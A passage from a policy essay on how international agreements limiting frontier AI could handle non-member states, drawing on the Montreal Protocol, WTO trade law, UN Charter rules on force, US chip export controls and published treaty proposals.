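Finke nevertheless recommends four months for an agreement on AI. The proposal assumes that NATO's members and China have capped the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, while some less capable states remain outside. If one of these states, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre, the members should be able to free themselves from the cap in time to stay ahead. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of such a data centre so far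 took about that long.

The figure depends on members noticing at once. If they discovered the building site after two months, they would not be free to respond until two months after it was finished. The notice period could be longer if members could monitor chips well enough to see the build-up coming, or could prevent it, as Finke recognises. The quickest plans for the very largest data centres allow twelve months, which also supports a longer notice period, though construction could speed up.

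Withdrawing in response to an outsider could also end the agreement, even if the outsider is small and has not trained anything. The cap would leave members' existing computers in place, so a member that left could exceed it as soon as its notice period ended. If the United States or China left, the other would have four months to decide whether to follow, and the agreement would probably not survive.

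Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. The agreement would still expire after five years unless its members approved conditions for relaxing the cap or extended the agreement for two more years. One precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited its members' warships for about fourteen years. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan had given notice.

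If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state can generally leave only if all the parties agree, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention also lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke suggests that an outsider's sudden chance to overtake the members might qualify. That would be hard to argue, because the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone drafting an AI agreement today would foresee this one.

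## Is it lawful and fair to penalise a state for not joining?

No state has to join a treaty, but other states can often make it expensive to stay out. The law allows this because a state may generally stop trading with another unless it has promised otherwise. In a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in 1986 that cutting off trade and aid did not break the general rule against interfering in another state's affairs. But the court also found that the American trade embargo violated a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries.

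Most states have joined the WTO and so promised to limit their restrictions on trade. A state can sometimes suspend such promises to a country that has broken a duty owed to it. But a country that never joined the treaty on CFCs doesn't break it by making them, so members can rarely use this justification. Their penalties have to comply with the trade rules.

### The trade rules and their exceptions

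The main rules on trade in goods are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that is now part of WTO law. Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to one country's product must give it to the same product from every other member. Article XI forbids most import and export bans and quotas but allows tariffs. Article XIII requires a member that restricts quantities to treat all other members alike.

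Suppose that in 1991 Canada buys CFCs from the United States but refuses identical CFCs from India, which has not yet joined the Montreal Protocol. These countries all belong to the GATT, so Canada appears to be breaking all three rules and needs an exception.

Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) provides several exceptions to the agreement's trade rules. Paragraph (b) covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Paragraph (g) covers measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, if the country also restricts its own production or consumption. A measure must also satisfy the article's opening clause, which prohibits disguised protectionism and arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail.

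The Protocol's negotiators discussed these exceptions before they agreed on the ban. In February 1987 their trade sub-group provisionally concluded that paragraph (b), and possibly (g), would permit the ban, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on that session. Several experts thought the ban would not discriminate if it exempted outsiders that could show they were complying.

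A legal expert from the GATT secretariat advised the negotiators in April, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the following session. The expert thought paragraph (b) would cover the trade article but stressed that only the GATT's members could decide this, normally after one complained about another. The expert also gave a practical rather than a legal warning that the more products the ban covered, the more likely a challenge would be.

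In the Canadian example, paragraph (g) fits well, since the ozone layer is arguably an exhaustible resource and Canada is cutting its own use of CFCs. Paragraph (b) is harder to satisfy. The OECD notes that earlier trade panels did not consider a measure "necessary" if a reasonably available alternative was more consistent with the trade rules. India could argue that paying countries to switch would protect the ozone layer without a ban. Canada could answer that if a country refused the payments, its factories could still take over the customers of factories that had closed.

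The exemption for compliant outsiders helps most with the opening clause. With the exemption, Canada is treating India differently because of India's CFC policy rather than its failure to ratify. The exemption also mattered for Taiwan, which could not join the Protocol because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Taiwan was negotiating to join the GATT in the early 1990s. Without the exemption, a ban on products from Taiwan would have been hard to defend once it was a member, if it was already following the Protocol's limits.

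### Shrimp and turtles

The leading rulings on how to apply Article XX come from a dispute over an import ban that the United States imposed on its own. A 1989 US law barred imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm sea turtles, unless the United States certified the exporting country. To be certified, a country in practice had to require its trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO in 1997.

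They had some reason for confidence, because in 1991 a GATT panel had ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna imposed to protect dolphins. As the WTO explains, the panel feared that any country could otherwise ban imports merely because the exporter had different environmental, health or social policies. But the GATT's members never adopted that report, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim under paragraph (g). The United States still lost because of how it had applied the law. It had given countries in the western hemisphere, mainly in the Caribbean, money, technical help and more time to adapt, but had not offered the same to the four Asian countries. It had also required exporters to adopt essentially the same programme as its own.

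The United States kept the law but changed its guidelines in 1999 to accept foreign programmes that were "comparable in effectiveness". It also took part in negotiations on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia complained again, arguing in part that the United States was still setting policy for other countries. In October 2001 the WTO Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. It said that the measures Article XX allows commonly make imports depend on the exporting country's policies, and that rejecting such conditions automatically would make most of the exceptions useless. The United States had to keep making serious, good-faith efforts to reach an agreement, but it could maintain the ban without having concluded one.

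Srivastava and Ahuja (2002), in *Mainstreaming environment through jurisprudence*, found that the embargo had a negligible economic effect on India's shrimp exports and that the turtle devices cost little. They thought the principle mattered more, because the ruling confirmed that a country could restrict access to its market to protect the global commons if it did not discriminate. The low cost also made this an easy case, since fitting the devices is much easier for an exporter than giving up an industry.

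The Montreal ban would probably pass these tests. Any state could join the treaty, and every qualifying developing country could get extra time and, from 1991, money. The Protocol also lets each government choose how to meet its limits, so an outsider could meet the same limits with its own mix of taxes, quotas or bans.

### Has anyone challenged such a ban?

Nobody had challenged the Protocol's trade measures by 1997, according to the OECD. The WTO counted about 20 environmental agreements with provisions that could affect trade, and said on a page archived in January 2009 that nobody had yet challenged an action taken under any of them. No such case seems to have followed. Whether a treaty can lawfully ban trade with non-parties therefore has to be judged by argument and analogy. The WTO's environment committee was most concerned about disputes in which one side had not signed the treaty,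 since the WTO would then be the only possible forum.

A fishing dispute nearly led to a WTO ruling on this question. In 2013 the Faroe Islands left an arrangement for sharing herring catches with their neighbours and more than tripled their own quota. The European Union responded by banning imports of their herring and mackerel. Denmark, an EU member that also represents the islands at the WTO, filed a complaint against the EU on their behalf, but the two sides settled in 2014 before a panel could rule.

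Suspicion of green trade rules remains strong. In February 2025 five members, including Indonesia, Russia, Brazil and the United States, warned at the WTO that European environmental measures could be barriers to trade, according to Agence Europe's *Several WTO members criticise EU environmental measures that affect trade*. A briefing by TESS, a Geneva forum on trade and the environment, lists arbitrary discrimination and disguised protectionism among the concerns in the talks on a plastics treaty.

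A challenge at the WTO today might never reach a final ruling. The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019. Asmelash (2022), in *The WTO DSS as Forum for Climate Litigation*, calls it "now-defunct". A government that loses before a panel can appeal to the empty body, which stops the panel's report from taking effect. The EU, China and some other members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States and India have not. The lack of a working appeals body lowers the legal risk for states that want to penalise outsiders. But if an outsider retaliated with tariffs, those states might also be unable to get a binding decision against it.

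The same rules would apply to a ban on selling AI chips to states outside an AI agreement. Such a ban would appear to breach Article XI, but its supporters could rely on the health exception if they could show that the danger was real. They would probably also rely on Article XXI, which lets a state take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in circumstances that include war, other emergencies in international relations, and trade in goods that supply a military establishment.

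Governments disagree about how far Article XXI lets a state decide for itself whether security justifies a trade restriction. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that a state has wide freedom to decide what its security requires, but that a panel can check whether an emergency exists. In December 2022 other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs, and it appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeal. China complained about American controls on advanced chips that month, but by late 2025 no panel had ruled on them.

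### Latecomers and rule-makers

A lawful penalty may still be unfair to a state that did little to cause the problem. Argentina made this argument in the ozone talks. Its representative said industrialised countries were responsible for more than 80% of the pollution and emitted several times more per person than developing countries. In Argentina's view, poorer countries could not be expected to accept the same controls, and the major producers and consumers should bear most of the treaty's cost.

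Outsiders may also have had little say in the rules. China, India and South Korea, the developing countries with the most at stake in the trade ban, were not on the attendance list for either of the early 1987 sessions that worked on its text. Ghana complained in April that very few experts from developing countries were taking part. Colombia approved the report only with reservations, because it had not received the working papers in Spanish.

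Neumayer, in *Multilateral environmental agreements, trade and development*, argues that developing countries mostly fail to carry out environmental treaties because they lack money, skills and administrators, so trade penalties punish them without improving their conduct. This argument concerns members that break the rules, but it applies equally to outsiders that would join if they had the means, though not to those that can comply and prefer not to. Neumayer also cites a warning by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell that only powerful states use sanctions, and only to enforce rules that suit them. The United States has joined neither the Basel nor the tobacco convention, and other states have put little pressure on it to do so, which lends the warning some support.

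A different complaint is that a treaty can make the leaders' advantage permanent. In 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, described the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's special status for five nuclear powers as "nuclear apartheid". The five promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but more than half a century later all five still have nuclear weapons. A freeze on AI development could draw the same objection if it let today's leading countries keep using their best models while forbidding others to train equally good ones.

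Defenders of the nuclear treaty reply that members without nuclear weapons also gain, because their neighbours have given them up too. More than 180 states have accepted this bargain, though some did so under pressure. They might still be worse off if the treaty's inequality caused it to collapse.

### What an outsider owes to others

The case for penalties often starts from free-riding. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who restrain themselves under a shared scheme have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that nobody can give others benefits they did not ask for and then demand payment. A state that never asked anyone to protect the ozone layer could make the same objection.

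Not having agreed to a treaty is a weaker defence for a state that puts others in danger. A country that makes CFCs keeps the profit, while people everywhere bear some of the extra risk of skin cancer. They did not consent to that risk, and their claim against the country does not depend on having given it any benefit. The same argument would be much stronger against a foreign AI project that had a real chance of causing a worldwide disaster. But a government that does not believe in the danger will think rich countries are only protecting their lead, so the argument depends on evidence that states outside the treaty have reason to trust.

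Delays, funding and exemptions address part of the complaint about fairness. A draft from April 1987 would have given a grace period of five or ten years to countries that used less than 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms of the chemicals per person. The final Protocol allowed ten years and raised the threshold. The fund later shifted much of the cost onto the countries that had caused most of the damage. The exemption for non-members that comply protects a state that accepts the limits but objects to the treaty.

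Concessions such as extra time and money work best when every country will eventually be under the same rule. Neither ten more years nor money would have met India's objection to the nuclear treaty, because India objected to permanent differences in status between countries.

### Force against an outsider

The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against any state, whether or not that state has joined a particular treaty. The two main exceptions are self-defence and action that the Security Council authorises. The members of an AI treaty could not create a third exception by agreeing among themselves, because under Article 103 the Charter prevails over other treaties. This limit would apply to escalation clauses like those in the MIRI team's draft agreement.

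Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act just before an attack. Under the traditional test, which comes from a dispute over British forces' destruction of the American steamboat *Caroline* in 1837, the need to act must be so immediate that there is no time to deliberate. Far fewer governments accept force against a danger that may develop later. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, saying it had to stop Iraq from building a bomb, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Many lawyers also considered the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 unlawful, though the Council did not condemn them.

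A dangerous AI project fits the self-defence exception poorly. Its developers may intend no harm, and a laboratory accident is not normally an armed attack by a state. Someone who thinks the project could cause human extinction might reply that the usual test of imminence makes no sense if nobody could act after the system escaped. They would call a threat imminent when the last chance to stop it is about to pass. Some lawyers accept a version of that idea for terrorist attacks, but the attacker's intention is usually clear in those cases. Applied to AI, the idea would let a government bomb a rival's data centre based on a disputed forecast, and the rival could use the same reasoning to strike first.

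International law also has a plea of necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation to avert a "grave and imminent peril". It suits accidents better than self-defence does, because it does not require an attacker. But it cannot excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, which include the ban on aggression.

The Security Council has more freedom, because it can act against any "threat to the peace" without waiting for an attack. In 2014 it applied that description to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. It can also bind states that have not joined a treaty. In 2004 it ordered every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could order a state to stop an AI project, impose sanctions if the state refused and, as a last resort, authorise force.

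That would take nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Council could therefore act against a project in a smaller country if none of the five vetoed it. But the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers, could each veto action against projects in their own countries.

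## How far does advanced AI resemble the technologies that treaties have restricted?

The trade ban on CFCs had favourable conditions, such as few producers and substitutes that soon became available. The table rates five technologies on six such conditions. "Good" means the condition makes it easier for a treaty to cope with outsiders, and "poor" means it makes it harder. The ratings are rough judgements.

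| Condition | CFCs | Tobacco | Chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a substitute? | Good: new coolants within a few years | Mixed: smokers can quit, with difficulty | Good: major powers have better weapons | Poor | Poor: existing models do only part of the job |
| Do inputs pass through a chokepoint? | Good: few producers | Poor: the plant grows in many countries | Poor: many ingredients are ordinary chemicals | Good: bomb material is hard to make | Good for chips, poor for methods and trained models |
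| Can members see outsiders' activity? | Mixed: air samples reveal it, years late | Mixed: legal sales yes, smuggling no | Poor: a small plant is easy to hide | Mixed: tests yes, enrichment less so | Mixed: big data centres yes, small clusters no |
| How much of the harm can one outsider cause? | Good: only its share | Good: mostly harms its own people | Mixed: a massacre, not a global disaster | Poor: a catastrophe | Disputed: anything from a share to all of it |
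| How much does it gain by staying out? | Good: little | Mixed: jobs and tax revenue | Good: little, for most states | Poor: protection from attack | Poor: possibly a great deal |
| How long does denial last? | Good: until demand faded | Not tried | Poor: the recipes are old | Good: decades, for most states | Poor: perhaps a year or two for a given ability |

Of the technologies that treaties have restricted, nuclear weapons are the most similar to frontier AI. AI's supply chain is narrower, which would help a treaty, but cutting off a state that has not joined would probably stop working much sooner than it would with nuclear weapons.

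### The chip supply chain

Developers need algorithms, data and computing power to train a model. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and steal, as Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out, so they are hard to police. Computing power depends on physical chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. The MIRI Technical Governance Team lists the main suppliers:

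- American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips.
- TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, in only a couple of plants.
- The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits.
- SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for the fast memory that the processors need.

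Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with nuclear supplies. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A few governments could therefore cut off a state that did not join an AI treaty more thoroughly than nuclear suppliers ever cut off India.

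How well a treaty could keep advanced AI chips from states that do not join depends on China. The MIRI team thinks that if China, the United States and its close allies acted together, no other country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips. If China stayed out, it would still have its own chip industry. Huawei designs AI chips and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces them, though without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the Dutch government has never let ASML sell to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine but had not yet made working chips with it.

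The chips also have many harmless uses, so a country that cannot buy them loses medical research and office software along with the ability to train a frontier model. That makes the threat of withholding chips stronger, but it also gives outsiders a better reason to complain and chipmakers a bigger market to lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues think restricting access could become impossible if whole economies come to depend on the same chips that advanced AI needs.

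### American chip controls

The United States already has trade controls similar to those that some treaties impose on states that have not joined. Since October 2022 it has required companies to get a licence before they sell the most advanced AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to China. Unlike a treaty's trade ban, these controls do not let China regain access by accepting limits on its AI development. They can therefore provide evidence on whether denying a state this technology slows its progress, but not on whether it would persuade a state to join a treaty.

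For several years Chinese companies could legally get round the controls by renting computing power abroad, because the chips never entered China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, issued a rule to stop this. BIS (2026) said it wanted to ensure that companies could not use data centres in third countries to circumvent the existing restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes, which took effect on 19 November:

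- Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. This includes companies based elsewhere whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and companies from Macau and other places under an American arms embargo.
- They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because the United States fears that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt.
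- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a customer's design falls outside the controls.

The licences for those five countries show a problem that any treaty would face if it denied chips to outsiders. Chips are small, valuable and easy to resell, so members would have to watch buyers in friendly and neutral countries as well as in the outsiders. The Montreal Protocol had less trouble with this because a refrigerator factory needs a steady supply of coolant, while a data centre can use the same chips for years.

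The November rule is too new to have shown any effect. Evidence on the earlier controls suggests that they have left China short of computing power without keeping its models far behind. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that by 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China had about 15%. Some of that difference reflects America's earlier start and larger investment. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

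A comparison of models shows a much smaller gap. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days before the model's release a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out this month.

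These lags somewhat understate the American lead. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, and benchmark scores do not show how many customers a company has the chips to serve. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared. *America First*, a commentary on whether the United States could slow AI down alone, says that no other country can produce a frontier model. Even so, after four years of controls, the gap between the models that people can use is a matter of months.

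Chinese developers have got round the shortage partly by using chips that were still legal. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first rules and sold to China until the United States banned them in October 2023. Gomes cites R1 as evidence that export controls alone cannot prevent highly capable models, but it is better evidence of a gap in the rules than of the failure of a complete ban. Chinese developers have also made better use of the computing power they have. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls Chinese researchers "incredibly inventive" despite their having far less of it.

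Others have smuggled the chips. Gomes reports that between October 2024 and May 2025 one network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, before the US Justice Department broke it up. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. If one buyer had put them all in one cluster and run them at 40% of their peak speed, they could have performed nearly 7 × 10²⁵ operations a year and reached 10²⁶ in about eighteen months. Many regulators have treated that amount of training compute as the mark of a frontier model.

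Gomes argues that restricting access can make AI less safe by moving it to places where nobody can oversee it. The smuggling case supports part of this, since some activity did move, as in the pollution example at the start. But Nvidia sells more than $100 billion of data-centre products a year, so a network of this size replaced only a small part of what China might otherwise have bought.

Commercial interests in the selling country may weaken the controls more than smuggling does. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, whereas the chemical weapons treaty put only about 1% of American chemical exports at risk. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this kind of pressure in any system that denies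 a technology to other states. They note that after the Cold War, the strict Western committee that had controlled exports to communist countries gave way to a weaker arrangement because governments felt less threatened and companies wanted to sell.

### Why denial may decay

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips fit in two ordinary servers, and at least one draft AI agreement would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored. Each chip, a 2022 model, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the cluster would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year. It would need five years for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, so a government might conclude that it was harmless.

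But developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If outsiders share that gain, a run that needed 10²⁴ operations would need only a sixth as many a year later. The table shows how long the same sixteen chips would then take, with a threefold gain for comparison.

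| Start of the run | Length with sixfold gains | Length with threefold gains |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 years | 5 years |
| In 1 year | 10 months | 20 months |
| In 2 years | 7 weeks | 7 months |
| In 3 years | 8 days | 10 weeks |

A patient outsider would finish soonest by waiting before it starts training. With sixfold gains each year, the quickest plan is to wait about 15 months and then train for about seven, which takes less than two years in all. With threefold gains, the quickest plan takes about two and a half years. Halving the yearly gain therefore gives the treaty's members only about eight more months.

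Members could respond by lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters. If gains were sixfold a year, keeping the run at five years would require cutting the limit from sixteen chips to two after one year, and to less than half a chip after two, so members would soon be trying to register every powerful gaming computer.

These numbers could be too pessimistic. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. A sixfold gain at a leading company might therefore be considerably smaller for somebody with sixteen chips.

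They could also be too optimistic, because progress may have sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. OpenAI recently published figures on how well 13 of its models, after pretraining alone, predict text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that these predictions have improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs may explain some of this improvement, so the speed-up does not give a new figure for efficiency.

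Anthropic's models are the clearest recent sign that developers can now get more capability from the same amount of computation. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released this year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that some of these models advanced the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Belfield's figure, so most of this year's Claude models used less than five times as much computation and can do far more.

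Belfield warned in 2024 that a plan based on controlling chips would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly. Anthropic now thinks a threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses some capable models. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had recommended 10²⁵ instead since June, and that rules should also account for what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)).

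The disclosure has started an argument about whether agreements based on computing power can still work. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most such proposals, because unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than their designers assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the effect depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities need. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest models took more than 10²⁶ operations. If one took 3 × 10²⁶ and methods have since become three times as efficient, an outsider would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it, which would take a small cluster of sixteen H100s 500 years. If efficiency kept tripling each year, the same cluster could do it in about two years if it started five years later.

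This assumes that outsiders share in the gains from research. An outsider with few chips that had to make every discovery itself would progress much more slowly, and its chips would eventually wear out. The MIRI team thinks such an outsider would need many years of research to cancel out a coalition's advantage in computing power. How long chip controls can hold outsiders back therefore depends heavily on what the members publish. The Montreal Protocol asked its parties only to discourage exports of technology for making CFCs. An AI treaty that likewise only discouraged members from publishing research would quickly weaken its own controls on chips.

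Open-weight models are a bigger weakness, because an outsider can download one instead of training its own. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind closed ones, close to Raschka's figures. Running a model has also become much cheaper. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of using a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Chip controls can only delay new abilities, because they cannot take back those already published.

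### What members could see

Belfield expected the largest training run in 2030 to use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. Nobody could hide a project of that size from satellites. Smaller projects are harder to spot. The 5,300 smuggled chips would have needed roughly seven megawatts, which is ordinary for a commercial data centre. Sixteen chips use about as much power as ten electric kettles. As methods become more efficient, equally dangerous projects will need less computing power and so become harder to detect.

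Inside a member state, inspectors could make up for this. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an unapproved training run would be extremely difficult to hide from inspectors who could question staff and examine hardware. But a state outside the treaty has not agreed to let inspectors in, so members would have to rely on satellites, spies, defectors and records of who had bought chips. The records would work best for chips sold after the treaty began, and much less well for those already in circulation.

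Research is even harder to observe than hardware. Inspectors can count warheads without making them useless, but Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a cyber weapon loses most of its value once others know about it, so states may especially resist inspection of digital weapons.

### Would major powers give up something they cannot replace?

A coalition that controls chips has real power over a country such as Brazil. It has much less over China and none over the United States, so a strict limit on frontier AI would require both to restrain themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. They consider three treaties that might seem to be exceptions:

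- The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of these weapons. But nuclear weapons were a better deterrent, and a disease could spread to the side that used it. The convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. It restricts where states may put them rather than whether they may develop them, and by then the superpowers had largely lost interest in the idea.
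- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that would have wasted a lot of money without changing the strategic balance. When the technology began to look useful, the United States left.

The missile treaty is a slightly better precedent than this suggests, because it also banned developing and testing missile defences based at sea, in the air or in space. But neither side thought it could make the missile defences it was giving up work.

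Other cases mostly fit the claim. The major powers that gave up chemical weapons still had nuclear ones, and those that stopped nuclear tests could rely on simulations and results from earlier tests. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based medium-range missiles, but they kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the hardest case for the claim. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power, and Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to scrap dozens of them and build almost none for ten years, although no other weapon could clearly replace them. But the treaty limited numbers more than technology, and each navy kept a large fleet and continued to build cruisers and submarines. An AI agreement that let each side keep its existing models and data centres while limiting new ones would resemble this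 treaty more than a ban.

The claim is also hard to test. After a government gives up a weapon, people can usually argue that the weapon was not very useful or that something else could do the job, so a true exception might be hard to recognise. The record also contains few technologies of comparable importance, which makes it better evidence that such an agreement would be difficult than that it is impossible.

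Supporters of limits reply that AI differs from earlier weapons because its owner might lose control of it. A government has no military reason to build a system that would not obey it, even if its rival builds one. If both governments believe this, they need assurance about each other more than they need penalties, as in the earlier example of a disaster that any one state could cause. The Center for American Progress argues, more practically, that work on controlling AI is short of time rather than chips, energy or money, and that the United States and China could create that time together.

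The history of biological weapons gives this reply some support, since one reason states gave them up was the danger to the user. But it also weakens the reply, because the Soviet Union knew of that danger and still secretly expanded its programme after joining the convention, partly because it suspected that the Americans were cheating too.

A government would stop developing advanced AI only if it believed that the technology was dangerous, that its own developers could not avoid the danger by being careful, and that stopping was safer than coming second to a rival. An essay in Lawfare that criticises the AI race describes the racers' view that the winner might gain unassailable military dominance and the loser might face annihilation. A government that thinks it has a 5% chance of losing control of its own system and a 30% chance of being dominated by a rival may well keep going.

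Technical progress could change these estimates in either direction. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a future in which developers learn to make one class of systems reliably do what their owners intend. States with such systems would have little reason to risk building others, and keeping the technology from everyone else might be enough. If each more dangerous system instead offered another large advantage, the leading powers would have to limit themselves. The American government has so far acted with both possibilities in mind, agreeing to a dialogue with China and then tightening chip controls on Chinese companies.

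## What do proposed AI agreements do about states that do not join?

All the detailed plans for an international limit on frontier AI come from researchers, and no government has adopted one. Most of the plans put pressure on states that do not join by restricting their trade or their supply of chips. The plans differ in how much these states would lose and in what they could do to regain access.

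### Trade only with certified countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The organization would set minimum safety standards, and each government would apply them to its own firms. A country could fail certification because its rules were too lax or because it did not enforce them, according to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. The proposal is modeled on the FATF, which lists countries with weak banking controls, and on the UN agencies for shipping and civil aviation.

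Certified countries could ban imports from uncertified ones if AI played a part in making the goods, and could stop selling those countries chips and other inputs. Trager and colleagues suggest eventually making both measures a condition of certification, so that a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate. That risk would make members less reluctant to enforce the restrictions. But the organization would have to be willing to take a certificate away from a large economy, which might be as hard as getting that economy to enforce the restrictions.

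The import ban would also be difficult to apply. A car part that an unsafe AI model helped to design would be at least as hard to recognise as a circuit board cleaned with CFCs, which the parties to the Montreal Protocol found no practical way to identify. Banning AI services that foreign companies sell over the internet would be simpler, because the buyer usually knows who supplies the model.

The plan covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector, and thought military arms control would take longer. A country could therefore keep its certificate while its armed forces trained a model that broke every civilian standard.

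Poorer countries could join cheaply, since the organization could monitor firms on their behalf and help these countries get access to safe AI. A small group of states could start the system and let others join later.

### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield proposes a narrower penalty. Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless an international AI agency had found that the country followed its safeguards. A country that failed could comply later and start buying again. The restricted chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so an outsider could still import phones, cars and ordinary computers. Belfield thinks an outsider could not avoid the ban for long by stockpiling, because AI chips go out of date within a few years.

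Belfield's proposal is modelled on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). But the agency would look at how a buyer regulates frontier AI throughout its territory, so the proposal is closer to the stricter rule that nuclear suppliers adopted in 1992.

Belfield's proposed agreement would need only the countries that dominate the chip supply chain, which he lists as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They could begin with a registry of chips, using reports from as few as six companies, then add audits and later build security features into the chips. They would withhold chips from non-participants only in the last phase. Belfield expects them to enforce this ban because they would not want a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, to undercut their own rules. In Barrett's view, the same selfish motive made the Montreal Protocol's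 trade ban credible.

Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Still, the agreement would let China regain access to chips if it accepted checks, an option that American export controls do not offer.

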